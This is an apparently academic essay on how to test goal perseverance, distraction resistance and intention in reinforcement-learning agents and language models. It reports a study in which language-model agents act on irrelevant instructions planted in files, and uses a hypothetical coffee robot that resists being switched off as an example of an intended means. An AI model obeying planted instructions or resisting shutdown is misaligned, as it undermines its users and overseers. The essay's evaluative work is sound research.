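The chance level for a trained agent choosing between two equally near goals can be far above 50%, because the agent may favour one of them. Suppose an agent has no memory but, because of small errors in its learned values, goes left nine times in ten whenever two goals are equally good. If a push returns it to a tie, its first and final choices will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. It would seem to persevere more often than most people do when playing alone, even though it makes a new decision each time. A Q-learner that always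 chooses the left-hand goal in a tie would score 100%.

To solve this problem, the tester also runs fresh starts, placing the agent in the cell where the push would have left it, with its memory cleared, and recording how often it goes left. The agent in the example goes left nine times in ten whether it was pushed into the cell while heading left or started there, so the test shows no perseverance. Any agent whose frozen policy depends only on the current cell must also go left equally often in both cases. A reliable difference between pushed and fresh runs therefore shows that something from the agent's past affects its choice.

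An agent can keep heading for A after a push without having A as a goal. Suppose an agent in the corridor repeats its last step 90% of the time and otherwise heads for the nearer restaurant, tossing a coin if they are equally near. It steps left towards A, and the push leaves it seven steps from A and five from B. If it repeats its step, it is six steps from each. If it repeats the step again, A is nearer and it will continue there. Including the coin toss, it ends at A with probability 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 86%. To rule out this explanation, the tester should use maps on which a wall forces the agent to start its way back with a step different from its last one.

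The appearance of the goals and paths also matters, especially at the crossroads. Arghal and colleagues gave their language-model agent a choice between two equally short paths, one of which contained a key that opened nothing, and found that useless objects of this kind influenced its behaviour. The two goals and the two paths should therefore look alike, and the tester should swap their positions between runs.

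Repeated runs on one map add little if the agent always does the same thing, so each run should use a different map or, better, a separately trained agent. If fresh starts confirm a chance level of 50%, agents must keep their first goal in at least 15 of 20 such runs for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Most agents trained for reward should fail the perseverance test, because each unnecessary return to the first goal takes extra steps, and training gradually removes behaviour that wastes steps. An agent that passes midway through training may just not have learned to switch yet, so the tester should repeat the test at several stages, as with devaluation.

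### Other ways to pass

Cheng and colleagues conclude that people form intentions, which a purely desire-driven agent lacks. Their evidence clearly shows that people choose differently from the desire-driven planner. But the planner has no memory, so it could not have stuck to a goal whatever its desires were. Before attributing the difference to intention, a tester has to consider agents that have some memory but no intentions.

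An agent that picks a goal at random and keeps it until it arrives will persevere after every push. Cheng and colleagues point out that this agent would not bind itself at the crossroads, since the open path still lets it reach either goal.

An agent that has already picked a goal should take the one-goal path less than half the time. Suppose that path leads only to A. An agent that has picked B must take the other path, which keeps both goals reachable, and an agent that has picked A can take either. If the agent picks each goal half the time and chooses at random between equal paths, it takes the one-goal path in a quarter of runs. The 86% and 64% that people reached after four steps are far above this. However, their 34% at the start is closer to a quarter than to a half, which might mean that some participants had already picked a goal when the round began rather than that they were avoiding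 commitment.

A penalty for switching goals also produces perseverance, and makes it the best policy. In the corridor, B is worth 3.7 more than A after the push. If the penalty is 5, a planner that keeps track of its current goal should continue to A. It is still maximising reward, but its reward now depends on which goal it was pursuing before. After a push of two cells, which leaves A eight steps away and B four, the difference is 7.5, so the same planner should switch. By varying the push, the tester can find the point at which an agent switches and estimate how large a penalty would explain its behaviour.

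This estimate does not settle whether the agent has an intention. Bratman also allows for plans to be dropped when the surprise is big enough, so a committed agent may have a switching point too. The tester can check whether the task itself penalises switching. If neither the training nor the test does, an agent that perseveres gives up reward.

Self-binding is harder to produce by accident, but a program can do it. In Cheng and colleagues' model, an agent begins without a clear goal, watches its own steps and infers which goal they suggest. The likelier goal then gets more influence on the next step, which makes it likelier still, until only one goal is left. They report that a version of this model reproduces self-binding. They regard it as a possible account of how people form intentions, so a program that passes in this way is not necessarily a counterexample. But their result does show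 that the behaviour requires only a feedback loop between actions and a running guess about the goal.

### When a committed agent should give up

The repeating agent and the agent with a goal differ most clearly in when they stop. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), describe an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which it may drop that goal. A 1994 summary of their theory, *Cohen and Levesque*, gives the central definition, under which an agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to become true, believes that it is not true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that it has been satisfied or that it never will be. The summary also lists properties that any theory of intention should capture, including that agents track whether their attempts succeed and tend to try again if they fail.

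These conditions translate into changes that a tester can make after the agent has set out. Suppose the task is to get two lamps lit, in either order, and the agent has started towards lamp A:

| Change | Repeating agent | Reward-maximising planner | Agent with a persistent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall blocks the direct path to A, and the detour makes B the better first choice | keeps walking into the wall | goes to B | takes the detour to A |
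| Walls seal A off completely | keeps walking into the wall | goes to B | goes to B |
| The tester lights A from outside | keeps walking to A | goes to B | goes to B |

No single row is enough, because the first separates the planner from the agent with a persistent goal, and the other two show that this second agent's persistence depends on whether the goal is still open. The definition refers to what the agent believes, so the tester must first check that the agent can recognise a sealed or lit lamp. The tester can do this by starting the agent next to one and seeing whether it turns away.

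*Towards Responsible AI* applies a similar idea to agents in Markov decision processes. It scores how strongly an agent's behaviour points to an outcome. It treats the agent as committed if this score stays high from some point on and drops sharply only when the agent believes it has reached the outcome or no longer can.

An agent that keeps a goal until it succeeds or failure is certain would be very stubborn. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* calls this fanatical commitment and contrasts it with relativized commitment, which the agent may also drop when some other specified condition holds. For example, someone going to the shop for a friend's medicine can stop when the friend recovers, even though the shop is still open. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, allow for such cases by letting an intention depend on background beliefs and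 other goals.

A revaluation test can tell the two apart. If lamp A stops giving reward while it is still unlit and within reach, a fanatical agent will keep heading for it, while an agent that was pursuing A for the reward will turn to B. A sensible committed agent should keep its goal after a one-cell push but drop it when the reason for pursuing it disappears. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani considers what principles should govern the cases in between for agents designed on Bratman's model.

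The agent that picks a goal at random can also satisfy Cohen and Levesque's definition, if its designer adds rules for dropping the goal. Cheng and colleagues object that such an agent leaves out how intentions are formed. This is a fair criticism of the agent as a model of people, but a tester who sees only behaviour after the choice cannot tell whether the agent deliberated or chose at random.

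### Results from language models

Published results of the three navigation tests on trained reinforcement-learning agents are hard to find. The closest recent evidence comes from language models in other tasks. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a game about filling fishing nets. The player chooses crabs, octopuses or fish, then gets a series of offers of each. Accepting more of the same animal fills the net, while accepting a different one wipes out the progress. Most of the models differed from people in how long they persisted. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed biases similar to people's.

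Because switching goals destroys progress in this game, some persistence is good play. A tester would have to calculate the best policy and count only the cases where the agent persists longer than that policy would. Human play is not the standard either, because the game is designed to reveal when people keep goals they would do better to drop.

The study's main task better separates commitment from repetition. On every trial, the player picks one of six potions to brew and then guesses its ingredients. The 175 human participants picked the same potion as on the previous trial 54% of the time, and their recipes were right 40% of the time. GPT-5.4, which played through a web browser as people did, repeated its choice on 84% of trials but was right on only 27%. It tended to repeat both the potion and the ingredients whether or not they had worked.

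Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something similar when the researchers set its randomness to the minimum. It repeated its choice of potion on 97% of trials and got the recipe right on 6%, about the rate expected from guessing. Counting only how often the goal stayed the same would make these two models look far more committed than people. By Cohen and Levesque's standard, an agent should try another way to reach its goal after an attempt fails, and trying the same ingredients again cannot help when the recipe never changes. GPT-5 also repeated itself, but mainly with recipes that worked, as would an agent that had simply learned which actions are rewarded. Molinaro and colleagues caution that newer models may behave differently.

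In other work, the operator assigns the goal. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates goal drift in language-model agents, partly through simulations in which an agent manages an investment portfolio and has to switch between goals such as high profits and low emissions. At the end, the researchers asked the agents what their goal was. When the goal had been switched without further pressure, agents that no longer gave the original goal almost always described a mixture of the two. Classifying each agent only as "kept" or "switched" would miss these mixtures. The results also show more about whether an agent follows an instruction than whether it sticks to a goal it chose, and what an agent states can differ from what it does.

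### Whether stubbornness is a fault

Perseverance is a mistake on the grid, because people were supposed to take the fewest steps and took two more than necessary. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* that the same tendency can be useful outside such tasks because it saves the effort of constantly comparing alternatives, protects a long-term goal from passing temptations, and provides motivation when the real benefit is too remote or abstract to guide each action.

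The corridor shows how the first of these could work. Switching to B saves two steps, so if working out a new plan takes longer than walking two steps, carrying on to A is quicker overall. This would explain why perseverance fell when participants had a few seconds to think without penalty. But saving effort is probably not the only reason people persevere. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults and young children chose between helping two kittens, one hungry and one lost. Most stuck with their choice after learning that it was the more demanding one, although switching would have required hardly any thought. Cheng and colleagues' own results with onlookers suggest that keeping to a goal also makes a person easier for others to predict and work with. In children, this kind of commitment appears at about six and is associated with better control of attention.

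A machine agent may get none of these benefits. If it can recalculate its plan instantly, acts alone and gets a clear reward, sticking to a worse goal only loses reward, so failing the perseverance test doesn't show that it is poorly designed. A fairer test would penalise replanning, for instance by making the agent wait a step each time, and check whether it perseveres more as the penalty increases. If it perseveres equally whatever the penalty, it is following a fixed habit.

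Holton and colleagues also describe how people stay committed to a goal without getting stuck on it. People seem to check mainly whether their current goal is still going well, rather than constantly comparing it with every alternative. In one experiment, participants responded more to a fall in the value of their own goal than to an equal rise in the value of another, and they paid less attention to the alternatives as they got closer to finishing.

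This suggests a test that an agent with only a simple switching cost would fail. Suppose an agent is pursuing a goal worth 10 while another, equally far away, is worth 8. In half the runs the tester lowers the first to 6, and in the other half raises the second to 12, so the alternative is always worth 2 more. An ordinary planner switches in both cases, and a planner with a switching cost of 3 switches in neither. An agent that mainly monitors its own goal will switch more often when that goal loses value than when the alternative gains it. The tester has to make sure the agent can see both changes equally well, or a failure to notice the improved alternative would look like a decision to ignore it.

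## Testing resistance to distracting events

An agent that returns to its first goal after a push may still abandon it for something unrelated. Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An integrative theory of prefrontal cortex function*, give the example of someone walking to work who notices a $20 bill on the ground. Pandžić and colleagues borrow the example to explain cognitive control, the only dimension of their definition that they measure on single events. Miller and Cohen define cognitive control broadly, as the ability to "orchestrate thought and action in accordance with internal goals". A behavioural test covers only one part of this ability, resisting prompts to do something else.

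Pandžić and colleagues treat the bill as a distracting cue that might lead someone away from their goal. Miller and Cohen instead use it to illustrate useful flexibility, since the walker gets the money only by updating the current goal and bending down. They argue that the brain has to respond to relevant changes and resist irrelevant ones. Damage to the prefrontal cortex, which they hold responsible for control, can impair either ability, so that patients persist with outdated behaviour or become easily distracted. Persistence with an outdated plan would look like control in a test that only checks whether an agent ignores things.

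### Local misinformation

Pandžić and colleagues measure control by local misinformation, the amount, in bits, by which an event made the action that then occurred less likely:

misinformation(a; e) = log₂ [ p(a) / p(a | e) ], if p(a | e) < p(a)

Here p(a) is the overall probability of action a, and p(a | e) is its probability when event e has occurred. Events that don't make the action less likely contribute nothing. *JIDT* (2014), which describes a software toolkit for calculating such quantities, gives the example of a misleading weather forecast. If it rains on 30% of all days but on only 10% of days forecast to be sunny, a sunny forecast followed by rain carries log₂(0.3 / 0.1) = 1.58 bits of misinformation.

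Suppose a distractor appears in 1% of an agent's steps. The agent stays on course with probability 0.9 without a distractor and 0.5 with one. Its overall probability of staying on course is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.896. Each time it stays on course despite the distractor, the misinformation is log₂(0.896 / 0.5) = 0.84 bits.

When the agent gives in, the distractor provides positive information. It raises the probability of leaving the course from 0.104 to 0.5, a gain of 2.27 bits. Over many appearances of the distractor, the average information is 0.5 × 2.27 − 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.71 bits. *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information* (2018) points out that this average can never be negative, so misinformation can be seen only in single cases.

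Because 99 steps in 100 contain no distractor, the distractor provides only 0.007 bits of information about the action on average over the whole record. If the previous action adds nothing, the endogeny formula also gives 0.007 bits, which is close enough to 0 to pass. Control and endogeny are therefore compatible, since no single event provides much information about the agent's actions overall, but a rare event can still strongly affect the action when it occurs. The distractors must be rare. If this one appeared in half of all steps, the average would rise to 0.15 bits, and the test itself would make the agent look more reactive.

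### Slips score high and perfect resistance scores zero

The formula does not include a goal, so it cannot distinguish resistance from a mistake. Suppose a reactive agent presses left when a lamp is on and right when it is off, but presses the wrong button one time in ten. If the lamp is on half the time, the agent presses left in half of all steps, but in only 10% of steps with the lamp off. Each slip scores log₂(0.5 / 0.1) = 2.32 bits, nearly three times as much as resisting the distractor in the earlier example. Slips are also much more common than resistance in that example. The reactive agent therefore averages 0.23 bits per step, compared with 0.004 for the agent that resists distractors, although Pandžić and colleagues predict no cognitive control for reactive agents.

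Counting only events that the tester has added as distractors would exclude these slips. It would not solve a second problem, which appears when the agent's chance of staying on course in the presence of the distractor varies:

| Chance of staying on course | Score each time it stays, in bits | Average score per distractor, in bits |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
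| 0.33 | 1.44 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.32 |

An agent that never gives in to a distractor scores 0, the same as a random agent. An agent that gives in nine times out of ten scores 3.16 bits each time it resists, and an agent that gives in about two times out of three has the highest average score.

The measure may describe how hard it was to take an action, but it is a poor measure of how well an agent resists distractors. Pandžić and colleagues say that it shows how strongly distractors competed with the action the agent eventually took. On that reading, 0 is a reasonable score for an agent that isn't drawn to a distractor, because it has nothing to overcome, just as someone who dislikes cake shows no willpower by refusing it. But their definition requires several misinformative events before an action counts as intentional, and they predict "strong" control for model-based agents. A planner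 that works out that a distractor is worthless, and passes it every time, would score 0.

Short records make the problem worse. In 1,000 steps, a distractor with a 1% chance of appearing at each step appears about ten times. A random agent with two buttons will split those ten presses evenly in only about a quarter of records. In the rest, one button seems less likely when the distractor is present, and pressing it counts as misinformation. With a split of seven and three, for example, each of the three presses scores about 0.74 bits. These errors do not cancel out, because the measure discards the cases in which the event made the action more likely.

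The total also depends on how the tester logs the distractor. Pandžić and colleagues add up the misinformation from every event, so a distractor logged as two events, a colour and a shape, would score 1.68 bits instead of 0.84. Unlike their synergy measure, this sum counts overlapping information more than once.

### Matched runs and a reference agent

These problems largely come from comparing an agent with its own average behaviour. It is better to compare it with what it would have done at the same moment without the distractor. For this, the tester replays the same run with and without the distractor, as with pushes. Over many such pairs,

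effect = p(on course without the distractor) − p(on course with it)

The effect is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the agent in the first example. It is 0 for the reactive agent if its rule doesn't depend on the distractor, because the agent then slips equally often in both versions. An agent that never gives in also has an effect of 0, but this is now the best result and no longer means the measure has failed.

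Matched pairs also simplify the statistics, because the only pairs that count are those in which one run stays on course and the other strays. Suppose that in 12 pairs only the run with the distractor strays, and in 3 pairs only the run without it does. If the distractor had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time.

A random agent also has an effect of 0, and so does the four-button device that passed the other four measures. The tester therefore has to check that the agent reaches its goal about as quickly as it did before the test. A random agent rarely does this, and the device has no goal.

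An effect of 0 could also mean that the distractor was too weak to lure any agent. To rule this out, the tester includes a reference agent that is known to be lured. If the reference agent ignores the distractor too, the tester has to repeat the test with a stronger one.

A strong distractor should prompt something that the agent has often done before, as Miller and Cohen's discussion of the Stroop task suggests. In this task, people see a word such as GREEN printed in red ink. Without instructions, they read the word, because reading is more practised than naming the colour, which requires control.

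*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides a way to build such an agent. Brown and Young used PPO, a model-free method, to train 298 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes. They trained some agents on one object and then on a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for every pair, and recorded which object it reached first. After training on the second object, agents were still attracted to features of the first, even features the second lacked. A tester could therefore train the reference agent to fetch a red cross, retrain it to fetch a black ring, and use the red cross as the distractor. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training sequence, so the tester should first confirm that the cross attracts the retrained agent.

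The reference agent shows that the distractor can attract an agent, but not that it attracts the agent being tested. An extra run without the goal helps check this. If the agent goes to the red cross in that run but passes it on the way to the ring when the goal is present, it has resisted something that otherwise attracts it. If it ignores the cross in both cases, it may have nothing to resist. The tester can then report that the distractor did not affect the agent, without calling this control.

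### Choosing distractors

A distractor must be irrelevant to reaching the goal, which is worth checking before the test. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict criterion from the theory of Markov decision processes. Two situations are equivalent if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to equivalent situations with the same probabilities. An object is irrelevant to the task if adding it leaves every situation equivalent to what it was before.

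Three types of distractor cover most of what an agent on the board could encounter:

| Distractor | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Useless object that looks like a goal | A copy of the marker in D2, placed in B1 with no reward | The object changes neither rewards nor moves |
| Small reward off the path | A coin in B1 | Fetching it costs more than it is worth |
| Irrelevant motion | Markings in the corner cells that change at random | The changes do not depend on the agent's actions or predict reward |

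A distractor can resemble the goal in shape, colour or both. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) adds objects of similar shape and colour to four robot-manipulation tasks. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally attracted agents more strongly than colour. They relate this to the type of image-processing network they used, so other kinds of agent may attend to different features. If an agent goes to the lookalike because it cannot tell it from the real marker, it has failed at recognition rather than control. The tester can check for this by placing the two at equal distances and seeing whether the agent chooses correctly.

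The coin does not meet the strict criterion, because it changes the available reward. Whether it is a distraction depends on its value. Suppose the agent is in B2, two steps from the reward in D2, when a coin appears in B1, one step to the south. There are no pushes, and the coin disappears once the agent has collected it. Continuing east is worth 0.9. Fetching a coin of value c brings c immediately and leaves the agent in B1, from where the reward is worth 0.81. With the discount for the extra step, the detour is worth

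c + 0.9 × 0.81 = c + 0.73

The detour therefore increases the total reward if the coin is worth more than about 0.17. A coin worth 0.1 is a distractor, since fetching it reduces the total from 0.9 to 0.83. A coin worth 0.3 raises the total to 1.03, so an agent that acts for reward should fetch it. The same calculation would settle the case of the $20 bill if someone could assign a dollar value to arriving late.

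### Dose, timing and the control event

Testing a distraction at several strengths is more informative than testing it at one. For useless objects or irrelevant motion, the tester can vary their number or their distance from the path. For coins, the tester can vary the value and find the point at which the agent fetches the coin in half of the runs. A planner with an accurate model should switch to fetching the coin at a value of about 0.17. An agent that leaves its path for a coin worth 0.05 is distractible. An agent that ignores a coin worth 0.5 may be committed to its goal, but it may also be unable to see the coin.

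These thresholds also show the limits of the test. A planner that recalculates after every step will ignore a coin worth 0.1 because fetching it is never worthwhile, even if the planner has not settled on a goal beforehand. Ignoring distractors that are not worth pursuing is therefore evidence that an agent acts for an outcome, but showing commitment requires the separate tests of goal perseverance.

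The distractor should appear where the step towards it differs from the step towards the goal. From B2, the coin is south and the goal is east, so a single step shows which one the agent has chosen. A coin in C2 would be on the way to the goal, so collecting it would not show which one the agent had chosen. The tester should choose the moment at random, because an agent with memory could otherwise learn when to expect a distraction. Testing both early and late in the route is also useful. People pay less attention to alternatives as they approach the end of a task, so resistance near the goal may not hold further away.

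The distractors should be new to the agent, like other disturbances saved for the test. Otherwise, the agent could learn to walk past worthless coins as a fixed response. The tester can instead teach the agent what coins are worth in rounds without another goal, and combine the coins and the goal only in the test.

The test also needs a control event, an event that ought to change the agent's plan. Without it, an agent that cannot see the distractor would appear to resist it perfectly. The control event should look as much like the distractor as possible and appear at the same place and time. For example, the distractor could be a silver coin worth 0.1 and the control event a gold coin worth 0.3. An agent that resists distraction well ignores the silver coin and fetches the gold one. An agent that ignores both either cannot see them or cannot change its plan, and one that fetches both is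 distractible.

A method for combining the two results comes from work on language-model agents. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, gave such agents 89 computing tasks with a piece of necessary information missing from the instructions. The missing information was in a place where the agent would probably come across it, such as a comment in a file, next to an unrelated instruction that it should ignore. Their score is

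alignment = cue use × distraction resistance

Cue use is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task after encountering the necessary information. It includes only tasks that the same agent could solve with full instructions, so that inability is not mistaken for a failure to notice the cue. Resistance is the share of encountered distractors that the agent did not act on. An agent that either ignores everything or obeys everything scores 0.

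Of the ten models, all current in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest cue use, at 85%, but resisted only 27% of distractors, so its score was 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 used 77% of cues and resisted 94% of distractors, for a score of 72%. Agents often finished their task but also carried out the irrelevant instruction. Mavali and colleagues would have missed most of these failures if they had checked only whether agents reached their goal, so the log also has to record how agents respond to the distractor. Six defences against unwanted instructions tended to make the agents ignore the necessary cues too. A test without cues would have counted this as an improvement.

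On the board, the tester can multiply the share of gold coins that the agent fetches by the share of silver coins that it skips. An agent that fetches each coin with probability 0.5 would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, so results need to be well above that.

### Results from trained reinforcement-learning agents

Published tests on trained agents mostly use irrelevant motion as the distraction, and their results complicate the prediction that model-based agents will show the strongest control. *TaskSense* (2026) reports that DreamerV3, a later version of the model-based agent that failed and then passed the LoCA test, averaged 777 points on standard control tasks and 397 on tasks with moving natural backgrounds. TaskSense, a modified agent that learns which parts of the image matter for control, was less affected by the backgrounds, averaging 490 with them, but did slightly worse without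 them, averaging 708.

Freed and colleagues explain why having a model can make an agent less resistant to distraction. Dreamer learns its model partly by reconstructing the images it sees. In their example of a self-driving car, this training rewards a model for reproducing the leaves on nearby trees as faithfully as the traffic lights, so a model of limited size uses part of its capacity on leaves. They replaced image reconstruction with an objective that trains the model to predict rewards and its own next internal state. On a set of control tasks with strong visual distractors, their agent earned more reward on average than earlier methods, both model-free and model-based. Resistance to distraction therefore depends more on what the model learns to predict than on whether the agent has one.

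*Dueling World Models* (2026) tests a planner in a 13 by 13 grid world with 0, 10, 30 or 60 distracting cells, which keep changing whatever the agent does. With a standard learned model, the planner's rate of reaching the goal fell to 57%. With a model that cancels out changes common to all actions, the rate stayed at 92% or 93% for 10 to 60 distracting cells. The planning method had no special protection against distraction, so the difference came from the model.

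The distraction in these results differs from the banknote. Changing backgrounds make it harder for an agent to learn or predict what its actions do, and it may then fail without turning towards the background. The walker who picks up the bill already knows the way to work. The planners that Pandžić and colleagues have in mind might still resist lures better than model-free agents in simple tasks where their models are accurate. Testing this would require giving all four kinds of agent the same coins or useless objects, with matched runs and a control event.

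Brown and Young's experiment comes closer to a lure, because their agents chose between objects that they could walk to. But calling the red cross a distractor after retraining on the black ring assumes that the ring is now the agent's goal, and the tester may know only that it was the goal of training. An agent that goes to the cross may still be acting for the cross rather than being distracted from the ring. Brown and Young found that, in about 90% of held-out pairs, a score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often, so the choices were far from erratic.

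### A useless key and a language model

Arghal and colleagues' study of GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model with publicly available weights, is the closest published example of the useless-object test. They gave the model a text map of a grid 7 to 15 cells wide and asked it to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. The model could see the whole grid, so it did not have to explore or remember hidden cells.

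The grids were changed by mirroring them, rotating them, swapping rows with columns, and exchanging the start and the goal. In 300 pairs of original and changed grids, the success rate and the share of correct moves did not differ significantly.

The next test added a key. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, so the model needed the key to reach the goal. It collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. In another version, there was no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key.

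The version with the door serves as a control event, though Arghal and colleagues did not design it as one. The model took the key every time it was necessary and left it 83% of the time when it was not. This result scores 0.83 by Mavali and colleagues' method, which suggests fairly good control but a noticeable tendency to take unnecessary keys.

The figure of 75% is harder to interpret because it has no baseline and rests on few cases, since only about 3% of the model's moves were wrong. If the key and the goal lie in opposite directions, every step away from the goal is a step towards the key, whether or not the key attracts the model. Matched runs without the key would show how many wrong moves go in that direction anyway.

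One test gave the model two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, and included matched control grids without the key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, clearly more than half, but the study does not report how often the model took the same path in the control grids. If the model took that path more than half the time even without the key, the key had less effect than the 67.3% figure suggests.

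The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the attraction of the key lowers success, but with about 100 pairs, a difference of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. The share of correct moves was slightly higher with the key (76.0% compared with 74.3%).

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys are important in games, and that the instruction to take the shortest route did not always override this association. If so, the key was a good distractor for the same reason as the word in the Stroop task. But the prompt may also have contributed. Even when the grid had no door, the prompt explained that keys open doors and that the model must collect a key before opening one. A model that took this as advice would pick up keys in case it needed them. A prompt that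 does not mention keys, or that describes them as useless, would help separate these explanations.

On grids without keys, the researchers also trained small networks, called probes, to read a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The maps were about 70% accurate and placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. A wrong turn can therefore come from a mistaken picture of the grid, which a behavioural test of distraction would not reveal.

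The probes show what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer, the model's chosen move did not change in any of 456 attempts, though it always changed when they altered all layers at once. The information behind a move seems to be spread across the network, and the experiments do not yet show which part of it would explain a step towards a key.

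### Control and commitment in children

Resisting distractions and keeping to a goal are tested separately, but they may depend on a shared ability. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *The development of commitment*, gave 25 five-year-olds and 25 six-year-olds the game in which a player eats one dot while another stays on the board and a new one appears. The new dot's sudden appearance tends to attract attention, so it is a distractor as well as an alternative goal. Six-year-olds went to the old dot 56.6% of the time, almost exactly the adult rate. Five-year-olds did so 44.2% of the time, which suggests the new dots attracted them, although the margin of error just reaches 50%.

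The children also did a test of attention. They saw a cartoon dog or duck, then a blank screen for a second, and then a cat or a frog. They had to press one button if a cat followed a dog and another button in every other case. A child who keeps the first picture in mind can prepare the answer, while a child who reacts only to the second picture will often press the wrong button when a cat follows a duck. The researchers scored each child by

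d′ = z(correct responses to a cat after a dog) − z(wrong responses to a cat after a duck)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution. A child who is right 90% of the time after a dog and wrong 20% of the time after a duck has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. A child who ignores the first picture responds the same way to every cat and scores about 0.

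Among the 49 children who took both tests, those with a higher d′ also went to the old dot more often (r = .40), so differences in d′ account for about 16% of the variation in commitment. Age explains some of this correlation, since older children did better on both tests, but a correlation remained after controlling for age (r = .32).

Zhai and colleagues think children need this kind of control before they can keep to a goal when new ones appear. Their results fit that explanation but do not establish it, because another difference among children of the same age, such as motivation or general ability, could improve both scores. They propose manipulating attention directly in a future study.

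The experiment is easier with machine agents. The tester can train an agent on the dot game and, while it is still on its way to the previous dot, make new dots appear either suddenly, with a flash, or gradually, keeping the distances and rewards the same. If the agent keeps heading for the old dot when new ones appear gradually but not when they flash, its apparent lack of commitment is at least partly a failure to resist distraction. The picture test also works for machines. An agent that responds only to what it currently sees cannot score above 0. For an agent with memory, the tester could show irrelevant pictures during the blank second to measure how well it retains what it has stored.

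## Finding which outcome an agent acts for

A step towards a red cross can be a lapse or a success, depending on which outcome the agent is acting for. To identify that outcome, a tester has to separate it from the other effects of the same actions. An agent that walks to D2 for the reward also crosses B2 and C2, moves away from A2 and ends up at the right-hand edge.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether an agent intended an outcome. Suppose the outcome were guaranteed under another action as well. If that other action would then be just as good for the agent, the agent intended the outcome. Intention here means the aim of an intentional action, which an agent can have without the settled commitment that Bratman describes.

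### One outcome, several reasons, particular circumstances

In the first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 100, the garage is worth 60 to Bob, and he does not care about the car. Burning the garage then leaves him 40 better off than leaving it alone. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone and gain the full 100, so he intended to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car anyway, burning the garage would still leave him 40 better off, so destroying the car was a side effect.

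Lawyers call this direct intent. Indirect intent covers almost certain side effects, such as the deaths of the passengers when someone blows up a plane for the insurance money. Classing an outcome as a side effect therefore does not excuse the agent.

An agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. If a robot that fetches coffee already had the beans, it could skip getting them and do just as well, so it intended to get them. By the same reasoning, if it resists being switched off before the coffee is ready, it intends to stay on.

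The first version of the test can fail when an agent has several reasons for an action. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which is a side effect. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 7, so donating is worth 12 − 7 = 5. If she would look good whether or not she donated, keeping the money would be worth 4. She would still donate, and the test would wrongly class looking good as a side effect. If two of the benefits were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 8, so she would stop donating.

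The second version therefore lets the tester guarantee a set of outcomes, if no smaller part of the set would be enough. Each of Alice's three reasons belongs to such a set of two outcomes. The newsletter does not belong to one, because any set that works with the newsletter also works without it.

The third version also accounts for the circumstances. For example, a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. On some days the signal does not arrive, but a submarine picks a direction at random and reaches the minefield anyway. The spy wanted this outcome but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. The tester should therefore guarantee outcomes only in the circumstances where they depend on the agent. On the board, this excludes rounds in which a push happens to land the agent on the reward.

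In full, an agent with policy π intended the outcomes Y in circumstances W if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y guaranteed in W]

and no smaller Y or W would do. U is the agent's utility, the total value to it of what happens, and E is the average over chance events.

### What the test corrects in an earlier definition

The idea of guaranteeing a set of outcomes comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The paper applies it to the example of a bomber who wants two people dead and would plant the bomb to kill either one.

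Their definition has two steps. The first is to identify what the agent intends to affect, such as whether a patient survives an operation. The second is to take the best result the agent considers possible as the intended one. A surgeon who operates and loses the patient therefore intended the patient to live.

Ward and colleagues show that the second step fails when the best result is outside the agent's control. In their example, a video app gets reward when its user watches. It gets even more if the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot make this happen. Under the earlier definition, the app intends the user to fall asleep but does not intend the ordinary viewing, even though it chose the video for that purpose. The new definition reverses both conclusions because it attaches intentions to outcomes in particular circumstances. They also prove that if an agent intentionally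 causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

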